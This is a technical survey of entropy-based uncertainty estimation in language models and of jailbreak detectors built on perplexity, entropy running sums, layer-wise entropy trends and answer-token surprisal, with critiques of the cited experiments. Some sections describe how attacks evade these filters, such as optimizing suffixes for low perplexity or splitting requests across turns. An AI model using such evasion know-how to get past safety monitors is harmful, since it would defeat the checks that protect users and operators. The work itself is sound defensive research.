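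Tomov and colleagues had much less success with probes on ambiguous questions. Their probes read the internal state at the end of the prompt and scored 0.56 to 0.65 on MAQA\*. The studies don't directly contradict each other, because these probes had to rank questions by a continuous quantity instead of separating two distinct groups, and the researchers had at most 468 questions. But the high AUROCs on Wikipedia text are not good evidence that a probe can separate ignorance from ambiguity in answers to questions.

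### Adding an answer to the prompt

Another approach is to give the model new information and see whether its predictions change, as the ignorant model's did after ten heads. Ahdritz and colleagues use this idea in a test that needs no labels or training. For each of several likely next tokens, they build a prompt containing the original text, that token, a marker for a new document, and the original text again. The small model then predicts the next token, and the score is the lowest entropy across these prompts.

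If the model doesn't know where Vänern is, seeing the sentence completed with "Sweden" should make it likely to repeat "Sweden", which lowers the entropy. After "Vänern is", seeing one continuation gives the model little reason to expect the same word again. Ahdritz and colleagues describe the accuracy as non-trivial.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024) designed a related method for whole answers, called iterative prompting, in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*. Tomov and colleagues describe it as measuring how robust a model's answers are to misleading information in the context. Suggesting a wrong answer in the prompt should have little effect on the answers of a model that has learned several right ones, but should shift the answers of a model that hasn't learned any.

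Tomov and colleagues object that iterative prompting makes unrealistic assumptions about how models behave. Research has found that models don't reliably stick to what they know when the context conflicts with it. In Tomov and colleagues' tests, iterative prompting scored 0.69 to 0.90 on TriviaQA, but only 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA\* and 0.56 to 0.66 on AmbigQA\*. Semantic entropy scored about the same, even though iterative prompting was designed for questions with several answers.

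The same weakness could affect the repeated-text test. If a model copies what it has just read regardless of whether it has better information, the drop in entropy measures copying. The coin example avoids this because its two models respond to evidence exactly as probability theory requires.

### Logit size as evidence

In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty with a single pass and no added information. They start from a problem much like the two coins. A model might have seen a question 3 times in training, with three different answers, or 3,000 times, with answers that fall into the same three groups. The probabilities can be the same in both cases, although the model has far more evidence in the second. They argue that logits grow as evidence accumulates in training, and that softmax discards this information.

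When asked to name a president, Llama 2 gave "Barack" a probability of only 0.377, because it had learned the names of many presidents. On an unsolved question about the future of the universe, it gave one hypothesis a very high probability, apparently because it had learned no other. These probabilities therefore make the model look more reliable on the unsolved question than on the one about presidents.

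Their method, LogTokU, takes the *K* largest logits at a position, $z_1$ to $z_K$, and their sum $S$. Its epistemic score is the evidence measure that Cui and colleagues also use, *K* divided by the sum of the logits after adding 1 to each. Its aleatoric score is

$$\sum_{k} \frac{z_k}{S}\,\bigl[\psi(S + 1) - \psi(z_k + 1)\bigr]$$

where ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The formula gives the expected entropy if the true probabilities are themselves unknown and the logits are the parameters of a distribution over them, called a Dirichlet distribution. With only two tokens, the scores are:

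| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 10, 10 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.091 |
| 20, 18 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.679 | 0.050 |
| 30, 28 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.684 | 0.033 |

If the ignorant model of the coin had logits of 1 and the informed one had logits of 10, LogTokU would separate them as intended. With logits of 20 and 18, the model gives one token a clearly higher probability, but the aleatoric score is still close to its maximum of 0.693 because it depends on each logit's share of the total, and those shares are nearly equal.

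When both scores are low, the model has strong evidence for one token, and when both are high, it has little evidence for any. A high aleatoric score with a low epistemic one means the model has strong evidence for several suitable tokens. A low aleatoric score with a high epistemic one means it favors one token on little evidence. Ma and colleagues give an example of this last case from a medical answer in which Llama 2 repeated a drug name from earlier in the text. Judged by entropy alone, the repetition would count as a confident answer.

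It is doubtful that the size of the logits supports this interpretation. Each logit equals the log-probability of its token plus log *Z*, which is the same for every token at that position. Log *Z* is therefore the only information in the logits that is missing from the probabilities, and all of LogTokU's gain over softmax has to come from it.

Ma and colleagues accept that adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but argue that training still constrains the scale. They rewrite the ordinary training loss as the loss of an evidential network, which is designed to accumulate evidence, plus terms that hold the logits down. The algebra is correct, but the added terms cancel any effect that adding a constant has on the evidential loss. For the logits 20 and 18, with the first token correct, the evidential loss is 0.644 and the added terms sum to −0.517, so the total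 loss is 0.127. Raising both logits by 10 changes these values to 0.660 and −0.533, and the total is still 0.127.

Two networks could even assign the same probabilities to every token and still get very different epistemic scores from LogTokU. The last step of a network computes the logits by multiplying its internal state by a matrix with one row per token. Adding the same vector to every row shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount, which can change LogTokU's scores but leaves every next-token distribution the same.

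The shared level might still track training evidence in a particular model, as a by-product of its starting weights and other details of training. Researchers would have to check this for each model, for example by comparing its logits with how often each fact occurs in the training text. Ma and colleagues instead validate LogTokU by using it to guide other tasks. Success on those tasks would show that the score is useful, but not that large logits mean more evidence.

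### Contradictory tokens

In *Kernel Token Contradiction*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) look at what the candidate tokens mean rather than the size of their logits. In their example, a model has written "$1," as the start of a price, and the likely next tokens are "699" and "499". The two prices contradict each other, which suggests that the model is uncertain about the price. After "$1,699 with", the likely next tokens are "an" and "the", which differ only in wording.

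The method, KTC, estimates contradiction from Wikipedia. For each token, it lists the tokens that most often appear directly before or after it. "699" and "499" share many of these neighbours because one can replace the other, so they count as contradictory. "An" and "the" share fewer. Each pair gets a non-contradiction score between 0 and 1. The score is 1 if one token is the beginning of the other, because the model could still add the rest.

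KTC puts these scores and the token probabilities into a matrix and computes its von Neumann entropy, which applies Shannon's formula to the matrix's eigenvalues. The result equals the ordinary token entropy if all the candidates fully contradict one another, and falls towards zero if they don't contradict one another at all. For two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, the result is 0.693 nats when the non-contradiction score is 0. When the score is 1, the result is 0.017 nats if the setting that controls how strongly compatible tokens merge is 3.

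Dentan and colleagues tested KTC on 16 models and two benchmarks of individual claims in English, French, German and Spanish. Claim-conditioned probability had the best average performance. KTC came a close second, but it was at least 8.2 times faster and didn't need a graphics processor. KTC did better on the claims each method marked as most doubtful. In the range where a method catches at most a fifth of the false claims, an average of 78 per cent of the claims KTC flagged were false, compared with 69 per cent for claim-conditioned probability.

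These results support removing harmless choices of wording from token entropy. KTC doesn't solve the problem of several right answers, though Dentan and colleagues describe it as isolating epistemic uncertainty. "Elsa" and "Anna" probably share many neighbours too, so KTC would tend to count a choice between them as a contradiction, even when either name would be correct. KTC also gives a low score whenever one token has nearly all the probability, so it misses confident errors.

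### Confident errors

The theorem of Tomov and colleagues limits confident errors on average, and even good models still make some. On TriviaQA, they found only a few questions on which Gemma 3 12B had low entropy and high epistemic uncertainty. Since each question has one right answer, the model was nearly certain of a false answer in these cases.

A model may make an error with high certainty because it learned something wrong or never learned the answer. Simhi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models also make such errors when they do know the answer. To establish this, researchers have to show that the model can answer the question correctly, and then find a prompt on which it gives a wrong answer with low entropy.

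For example, a model might answer "Canberra" with probability 0.98 when asked directly for the capital of Australia, but "Sydney" with probability 0.98 when the same question comes after an irrelevant story. If one other city has the remaining probability each time, both distributions have an entropy of 0.098 nats, so no entropy threshold could accept the right answer and reject the wrong one. More training on Australian geography might not help, because the model has already learned the fact and fails to use it.

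Such errors also show that the definition of epistemic uncertainty is ambiguous. It is large for "Sydney" if it means distance from the truth, but small if it means missing knowledge, because the model answered the direct question correctly.

Unanswerable questions can also be used to test for confident errors. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) uses 100 ordinary factual questions and 100 about subjects such as nonexistent people, fictional diseases and future events. The correct response to the second group is to decline to answer, so any specific answer is a fabrication, however low its entropy. This design establishes which questions can be answered, but a given model may still not know some of the ordinary facts. An uncertainty score could also do well by reacting to strange names in the questions, much like the question-side shortcuts that Seo and colleagues describe.

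### Questions with one short answer

The best reply to these objections is that entropy remains useful for the many practical questions that have one short answer. The guarantees of Tomov and colleagues apply in this case, and semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA in their tests. The first-token results of Gabriel and Wang, and the TriviaQA results for mean entropy from Vashurin and colleagues and from Ou and colleagues, indicate that entropy can be useful here without sampling many answers.

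The answer has to be short as well as unique, because the guarantees apply to entropy over answers rather than over tokens. When the reply is only a name, the two entropies are much closer.

Anyone using entropy this way also has to know in advance that the question has one answer. Asking which hormone is missing in type 1 diabetes has one answer, insulin, while asking which drug to take for type 2 diabetes has several. In a system that receives both questions, the same high entropy could mean that the model hasn't learned which hormone is missing or that it has learned that several drugs are suitable.

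## Experiments on the entropy of adversarial prompts

To stop an attack before the model answers, an operator has to rely on what the model computes while processing the prompt. The token probabilities from this stage measure how predictable the wording is, not the prompt's purpose, so they can expose an attack only if it makes the text unusual. The first automated attacks made the text conspicuously unusual, but many later ones don't.

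### Perplexity filters

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published a program that searches for a string of tokens to add to the end of a harmful request so that a model answers instead of refusing. The search does not select for readability, and the strings it finds are jumbles of word fragments and punctuation. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used the program on 67 harmful requests and measured the perplexity of each full prompt with GPT-2. Nearly 90 per cent of the prompts had a perplexity above 1,000.

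A simple threshold would still raise many false alarms, because some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, or contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and prompt length together. The attacks add a string to a complete request, which makes them long, so high perplexity is more suspicious in a long prompt than in a short one. In the test set, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, which were readable text with ordinary perplexity.

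*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) compares a perplexity filter on the whole prompt with a windowed filter, which splits the prompt into 10-token pieces and uses the highest perplexity of any piece. Suppose a 40-token request averages 3 nats of surprisal per token, and an attacker adds 10 tokens to the end that average 9 nats. The whole prompt then averages 4.2 nats, a perplexity of about 67, but the last window has a perplexity of about 8,100.

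Jain and colleagues set each threshold at the highest value found in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests with no attack strings attached. The filters therefore let all of these requests through and detect only the added strings. On each of five models, at most 1 per cent of the attacks passed the whole-prompt filter, and none passed the windowed one. The whole-prompt filter also flagged about 6 per cent of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged about 9 per cent.

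The researchers then changed the search to favour low perplexity as well. With a small weight on perplexity, the attacks almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20 per cent passed the windowed one. A larger weight made the attacks ineffective. With the small weight, strings of 10 tokens worked best, succeeding 52 per cent of the time and passing the windowed filter 32 per cent. The search programs of 2023 thus had trouble finding strings that were both fluent and effective.

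### Fluent attacks

Newer programs can generate readable adversarial prompts, which people could already write by hand. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested defences, including a perplexity filter, on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Their 100 jailbreak prompts came from public sources and used devices such as role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios. The perplexity filter flagged none of the 3,000 test records.

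This result follows partly from the choice of prompts. Pratap and colleagues define the jailbreaks they study as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range, and the 3,000 records reuse the same small collection. The test confirms that a perplexity filter is useless against such prompts, but it can't show what share of real attacks they make up.

Fluent attacks that add a string to a request might still be detectable from where the unusual text occurs. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores individual tokens instead of whole prompts. A more recent method keeps the order of the tokens and looks for a lasting change partway through the prompt.

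### A running sum of entropy

*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) uses entropy instead of surprisal. An attacker who picks only likely tokens keeps surprisal low, but entropy also depends on the tokens the attacker didn't pick. Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that high-entropy positions benefit attackers by offering more plausible tokens to choose from.

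Their test first needs a baseline. It takes the entropies in the operator's system prompt, which stays the same from one request to the next, and finds their median, *m*. It also finds the median distance of those entropies from *m* and multiplies it by 1.4826 to get a scale, *s*, comparable to a standard deviation. Each entropy in the user's message then becomes

$$Z_t = \frac{H_t - m}{s}$$

The test adds these values up as it moves through the message, and resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative:

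$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k)$$

The sum starts at zero. The constant *k* sets how much of a rise to ignore at each token, and is 0 in the main experiments. The test raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold. E. S. Page proposed this procedure, known as CUSUM, in the 1950s for continuous inspection.

Suppose the system prompt has a median entropy of 2 nats and a median distance of 1, so *s* is 1.4826. With a threshold of 4, a nine-token message might give:

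| Token | Entropy (nats) | $Z_t$ | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −1.01 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 1.0 | −0.67 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 1.01 | 2.02 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 1.01 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 1.01 | 4.05 |

Entropy is highest at token 2, but this raises no alarm because lower values soon cancel it. A smaller but lasting rise from token 6 triggers the alarm. The last reset before the alarm was at token 5, so the estimated start of the attack string is token 6.

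The mathematical guarantees for CUSUM don't apply here because they assume independent observations and a sum of log-likelihood ratios. The entropies of neighbouring tokens are strongly related, and entropy is not a likelihood ratio. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge this and claim only that the procedure works in practice.

### Results on perplexity-matched prompts

The benchmark has 1,012 attacks, each a harmful request followed by a string from one of five families of automated attack. Most of these families are designed to produce readable strings. The benchmark also has 1,012 benign prompts, half from a multilingual set of questions and half from a general set of instructions. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose the benign prompts so that their perplexities followed the same distribution as those of three of the more fluent attack families.

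The AUROCs on six chat models were:

| Model | Whole-prompt perplexity | Best windowed perplexity | Running sum of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The scores in the first column are near chance because of the matching, so they don't show how perplexity would perform on ordinary traffic, where benign prompts may well have lower perplexity than the attacks. Windowed perplexity is a fairer comparison, and the running sum clearly beat it on three models. On the others, the differences are small relative to the variation between test folds (a standard deviation of up to 0.12 for the running sum).

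Alshaalan and Rodrigues put more weight on F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. On LLaMA-2-7B, F1 was 0.82 for the running sum and 0.74 for the best windowed filter. Whole-prompt perplexity scored 0.67, the same as flagging every prompt in a balanced set. The running sum had the highest F1 on all six models, although its lead on Vicuna-7B was only 0.001.

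The running sum's advantage over windowed perplexity also grew when the benign prompts were harder to predict. With benign prompts chosen to have about three times the perplexity of the attacks, the running sum's average AUROC over the six models rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.884, while that of windowed perplexity fell from 0.833 to 0.804. This would help a service that receives a lot of technical or multilingual text.

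### Entropy or accumulation?

It would be easy to read the gap between 0.46 and 0.88 on LLaMA-2-7B as an advantage of entropy over surprisal. Another experiment in the same paper rules this out. Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied the running sum to surprisal as well, and also scored each prompt by its single highest value:

| AUROC on LLaMA-2-7B | Surprisal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single token | 0.783 | 0.706 |
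| Running sum | 0.918 | 0.878 |

Surprisal did better than entropy in both rows, and the running sum greatly improved both measures. Whole-prompt perplexity uses the same surprisals as the running sum that reached 0.918, so it did poorly because it averages them over the whole prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because they could take its baseline from the system prompt. They don't report the AUROC of mean entropy over the whole prompt, so how well the simplest entropy score would do is unknown.

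A sum, unlike an average, also grows with length. Suppose two messages, one of 40 tokens and one of 100, both have entropies averaging half a unit above the baseline throughout. Their running sums end at about 20 and 50. The threshold is 43.9 in the LLaMA-2-7B examples on the conference poster by Alshaalan and Rodrigues, so only the longer message would trigger an alarm, even though neither contains any change.

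The benign prompts match the attacks on perplexity, but the paper reports no matching on length. If the attacks are longer, some of the AUROC may come from length, which the classifier of Alon and Kamfonas used by design. Setting *k* to −0.5 adds half a unit at every token, which directly favours long prompts, and it raised F1 on all six models. This is only weak evidence that length matters, because the setting might also have helped by picking up small rises caused by the attacks. Reporting the AUROC of prompt length alone would be an easy way to check.

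The location of the alarms seems to support the opposite conclusion. On LLaMA-2-7B, about 80 per cent of the prompts that raised an alarm were attacks, with the alarm inside the added string. The other 20 per cent were benign, and no attack raised an alarm before its string began. For windowed perplexity, only 17 to 46 per cent of alarms fell wholly inside the string.

However, a running sum needs many tokens to reach a high threshold, and the attack string always comes last. Entropy would have to average 2.9 units above the baseline to trigger an alarm within a 15-token request. Alarms are therefore likely to come late, whatever causes the sum to grow. A better test would add ordinary text as long as the attack string to the same requests and check whether the alarms disappear.

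### Unseen attack families

The running sum has no trained weights, but its threshold comes from known attacks. To see how well that threshold transfers, Alshaalan and Rodrigues set it without one attack family and then tested it on that family and the benign prompts. They repeated this for each family, using pools of three, four and five families. With *k* at 0, the average F1 was:

| Families in pool | Running sum of entropy | Best windowed perplexity |
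|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

The running sum no longer outperforms windowed perplexity here. The comparison somewhat favors windowed perplexity, because it uses the window size that performed best for each model and family. With *k* at −0.5, the running sum was ahead by 0.02 to 0.03, which is small compared with a standard deviation of about 0.15.

The fall in F1 from about 0.8 to below 0.5 exaggerates the decline in detection, because a single family has only 100 to 312 attacks and benign prompts make up most of each test. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of attacks and flags 20 per cent of benign prompts. Its F1 is 0.80 when there are as many attacks as benign prompts, but 0.57 with 200 attacks and 1,012 benign prompts. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportions, and at a *k* of −0.5 it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, about the same as for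 windowed perplexity. Both scores still rank unseen attacks fairly well, but this test gives no strong reason to prefer the running sum.

All five families also place the attack string at the end of a request. Alshaalan and Rodrigues leave attacks at the start of a prompt, and instructions hidden in retrieved documents, to future work. A role-play prompt written in one style throughout might have no point at which entropy changes. Pratap and colleagues found a similar limit when they applied CUSUM to a score of how harmful each turn of a conversation seemed. CUSUM missed 87.9 per cent of the successful jailbreaks because attackers had split their requests into turns that each looked harmless.

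Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the test could also search for strings that keep entropy close to the baseline. They recommend using the score only as a first stage. In one experiment, they used it to choose which prompts to send to Llama Guard, a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. On a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2 per cent were attacks, this avoided 42.2 per cent of the calls to the first version of Llama Guard and 33.8 per cent of those to the second, with no loss of F1. They chose the score thresholds on the same stream to avoid as many calls as possible while keeping F1 at its best rounded value, so the saving on new traffic could be smaller.

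### Entropy trends inside the network

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci et al., 2026) looks for a gradual trend in entropy over the whole prompt instead of a change at one point. It also measures entropy at intermediate layers of the network, using a technique called the logit lens. This technique multiplies the internal state after a layer by the matrix that normally produces the final logits, which gives a rough next-token distribution whose entropy can be calculated.

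Nikolenko and colleagues' main trend feature, monotonicity, is the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2 nats and the typical direction is down, three of the four steps count and the score is 0.75. The typical direction was down for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B but up for Gemma 7B. The researchers call the method training-free, but anyone applying it to a new model would need labelled prompts to find the direction.

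The harmful prompts came from three similar collections, AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The benign ones came from UltraChat, a set of ordinary chat requests, and from the benign part of WildJailbreak. Mean entropy measured about 69 per cent of the way through the network separated AdvBench from UltraChat with AUROCs of 0.669 for Llama, 0.889 for Qwen and 0.617 for Gemma. Monotonicity at the same depth had an average AUROC, over all six pairings of a harmful and a benign set, of 0.941 for Llama, 0.941 for Qwen and 0.759 for Gemma.

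Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that average entropy carries little information about jailbreaks, and that trends carry much more. But they also note that mean entropy is strongest at the final layer, where the logit lens should give roughly the model's ordinary next-token distribution. Their appendix allows a direct comparison, with every figure averaged over the same six pairings:

| Model | Mean entropy, 69% depth | Mean entropy, final layer | Monotonicity, 69% depth | Monotonicity, final layer |
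|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.663 | 0.912 | 0.941 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.861 | 0.919 | 0.941 | 0.929 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.657 | 0.638 | 0.759 | 0.656 |

On these prompts, mean entropy at the final layer works nearly as well as monotonicity for Llama and Qwen, coming within 0.03 of the best monotonicity figure in the table. It is also the simplest measure and needs no access to intermediate layers. For Gemma, however, mean entropy is weak at both depths.

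The appendix figures may be too high. None is below 0.5, but the main text gives 0.458 for one trend feature on Gemma's final layer, where the appendix gives 0.553. This would happen if the appendix used whichever direction worked better in each comparison, but a real detector has to fix the direction in advance. The appendix also doesn't make clear whether harmful prompts had higher or lower mean entropy.

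### Benign prompts that resemble harmful ones

Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced the benign prompts with prompts from JailbreakBench that resemble harmful requests in wording and subject, such as "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste." The average AUROC of monotonicity fell from 0.941 to 0.348 for Llama, from 0.941 to 0.347 for Qwen and from 0.759 to 0.436 for Gemma.

The paper attributes this collapse to overlap between the two groups. But complete overlap would give an AUROC of about 0.5, and these figures are lower, so the benign prompts often had the supposedly harmful pattern more strongly than the harmful ones. With StrongREJECT as the harmful set, Llama's AUROC was 0.090, so the benign prompt scored higher in about 91 per cent of pairs.

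Nikolenko and colleagues describe the result as a diagnostic and say it does not imply more false alarms in typical use, where most requests are routine. That is reasonable for the average request, but a service also gets questions about medicines, computer security and the law, and a filter that wrongly flags those would fail users with a legitimate reason to ask. The researchers report this test only for trend features, so it is unknown whether mean entropy at the final layer would pass it.

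### Topic, style and length

The harmful sets consist largely of plain harmful requests. Jain and colleagues used one of these sets, AdvBench, as their example of prompts with no attack attached. The experiment therefore mostly compares harmful requests with benign ones and provides little evidence about jailbreaks, which disguise a request or add something to it. Nikolenko and colleagues also did not check whether the prompts got any model to comply.

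Harmful and benign collections can differ in many ways besides harm. In the appendix, the mean entropy of just the first three tokens, measured at 69 per cent depth, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.773 for Llama, 0.920 for Qwen and 0.819 for Gemma. For Gemma, this was higher than the AUROC for monotonicity. These scores probably come from how the collections phrase their openings, since an opening such as "Write a tutorial" doesn't reveal the subject of the request.

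Prompt length alone could affect the measured trend. A model has little context at the start of a text, so entropy often begins high and falls. Suppose it falls over the first five steps of every prompt and then falls as often as it rises. In a prompt with 11 steps, 8 would be downward, a monotonicity of 0.73. In a prompt with 101 steps, 53 would be downward, or 0.52. Short requests would then separate well from long ones, regardless of content. The JailbreakBench prompts in the appendix are single short sentences, much like typical AdvBench requests, so replacing the benign set may have removed a difference in length as well as in topic.

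Surface features could explain the results from early layers. In Llama, monotonicity already had an AUROC of 0.931 at layer 4 of 32, and the maximum entropy in a prompt had an AUROC of 0.930 at the first layer, where the network has done almost no processing. Longer prompts tend to have a higher maximum, so length may again be a cause. Nikolenko and colleagues leave comparisons with length, topic, vocabulary and perplexity to future work.

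*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with probes for malicious prompts. The probes did poorly on data unlike their training set, and methods that only count short word sequences performed comparably. Controlled experiments traced the probes' success to the form of the instructions and to trigger words. An entropy trend is a different signal, but it can pick up the same differences if the harmful and benign prompts come from collections written in different styles.

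Two of the three models in the entropy study also appear to be base models. They are listed as Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-7b, without the "Instruct" and "it" that Meta and Google add to the names of their instruction-tuned versions. The third, Qwen3-8B, is the tuned version, since Qwen adds "Base" to the name of the base model. A base model isn't trained to refuse requests, so a jailbreak has no refusal to overcome. Yet Llama and Qwen have the same monotonicity score, 0.941, which suggests that the separation doesn't depend on safety training.

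## Experiments on the entropy of answers to adversarial prompts

A detector can also measure how predictable the model's answer is once the model starts generating it. This requires generating a few tokens, but the signal then depends on both the prompt's wording and its effect on the model. Attacks make answers less predictable in some studies and more predictable in others, so a rule that catches one attack can miss another.

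### Surprisal over ten answer tokens

In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) expected jailbreaks to raise a model's uncertainty. They reasoned that a disguised harmful request resembles neither the openly harmful requests that safety training teaches a model to refuse nor the ordinary requests familiar from training. Their detector, SENTRY, has the model generate ten tokens by greedy decoding and computes a version of the TokenSAR score, which gives more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning. The score averages the surprisals of the chosen tokens, although they call it entropy.

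The weights add up to 1. If three tokens have surprisals of 0.05, 0.10 and 1.20 nats and weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the score is 0.865 nats, compared with a plain average of 0.45.

The main test used 50 benign prompts, 50 openly harmful requests and 50 adversarial prompts, which were harmful requests with jailbreak techniques added. The scores below are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the values:

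| Model | Benign | Openly harmful | Adversarial | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 94% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 100% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 100% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 96% |
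| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0% |

On Llama 3 8B, adversarial prompts scored about three times as high as benign ones. The openly harmful requests, all of which the model refused, scored slightly lower than the benign ones. On Vicuna, however, adversarial prompts scored lower than benign ones, even though nearly all the attacks succeeded.

Falcon3's answers to adversarial prompts also scored low, but every attack on it failed. Refusals tend to begin with the same few words, which makes them very predictable. When Falcon3 and Llama 2 refused openly harmful requests, their answers scored only 0.02 and 0.01. A low score can therefore come from a refusal or, as on Vicuna, from a successful attack.

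Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute the Vicuna result to weak safety training, because their method relies on behaviour that safety training produces. But by their own count, the DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of the openly harmful requests and Mistral answered 62 per cent, and both had much higher scores under attack, so weak safety training can't be the whole explanation.

The jailbreak text itself may account for much of the rise. For most of the models, the 50 adversarial prompts differed only in the harmful request, and the text around it asked for an unusual style of answer. A model may be unsure how to begin such an answer whether or not the request is harmful. On the DeepSeek model, the lower and upper quartiles of the adversarial scores were both 0.81, so at least half of the answers had the same score to two decimal places. They probably began with the same ten tokens, whatever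 the request was. Placing harmless requests inside the same jailbreak text would test this explanation, but the paper reports no such experiment.

### Comparison with a simpler score

SENTRY raises an alarm when the score exceeds the third quartile of the benign scores. Rubenbauer and colleagues compared it with the plain average surprisal of the same answers, which they call length-normalised predictive entropy, and with a small version of Llama Guard. The F1 scores were:

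| Model | SENTRY | Average surprisal | Llama Guard 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Weighting the tokens helped on five models, made no difference on Llama 2 and hurt on Vicuna. The comparison with Llama Guard is less informative, because Llama Guard needs a lot of text to classify an answer and received only ten tokens.

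Rubenbauer and colleagues calculated each F1 score from 150 answers and used a keyword search to identify successful attacks, counting any answer without a phrase such as "I cannot" as a success. They acknowledge that this works poorly for Vicuna and Mistral, which have no standard refusal phrase. Because of the ten-token limit, an answer that opened agreeably and then became a refusal would also count as a success. In an earlier manual check on Llama 3 8B, the same jailbreak techniques succeeded with 47 of 50 requests, while the keyword search in the main test counted all 50 as successes.

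The attack label may also cover more than jailbreaks. Vicuna's threshold was 0.26, and at most a quarter of its adversarial prompts and about a quarter of its benign prompts exceeded it. If only adversarial prompts counted as attacks, no more than about half of the alarms could be correct, yet the published precision is 0.70. That precision would be easier to explain if openly harmful requests that Vicuna answered also counted as successful attacks.

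A larger test with 200 prompts in each group gave similar results. SENTRY's F1 for adversarial prompts was 0.77 to 0.82 on the four Llama models and Mistral, 0.59 on Vicuna and 0.35 on Falcon3. The low figure for Falcon3 is hard to interpret because few attacks succeed against it.

### The first answer token

Some detectors need only the start of the answer. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (Candogan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared the entropy of the first answer token on 1,000 randomly selected benign and attacked prompts. After a benign prompt, one or two tokens usually had most of the probability. Entropy was higher under attack because the probability was spread over more tokens.

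The researchers kept only successful attacks, excluding the predictable refusals that lowered the scores on Falcon3. A deployed detector would also see failed attacks, although missing one matters less because the model has already refused.

Candogan and colleagues detect attacks with a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, rather than with entropy directly. They train it on the 50 largest probabilities at each of the first five answer positions, 250 numbers in all. The classifier can learn whether attacks raise or lower a given model's uncertainty, but training it requires labelled attacks.

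Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, fix the direction in advance. Their detector raises an alarm when the most probable first token has a low probability. They also put a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant." before the user's prompt, and divide the logits by a temperature chosen on training data. For AutoDAN, an automated attack that produces readable prompts, the AUROCs were:

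| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.887 | 0.958 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.890 | 0.921 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.708 | 0.895 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.771 | 0.747 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.171 | 0.796 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.047 | 0.937 |

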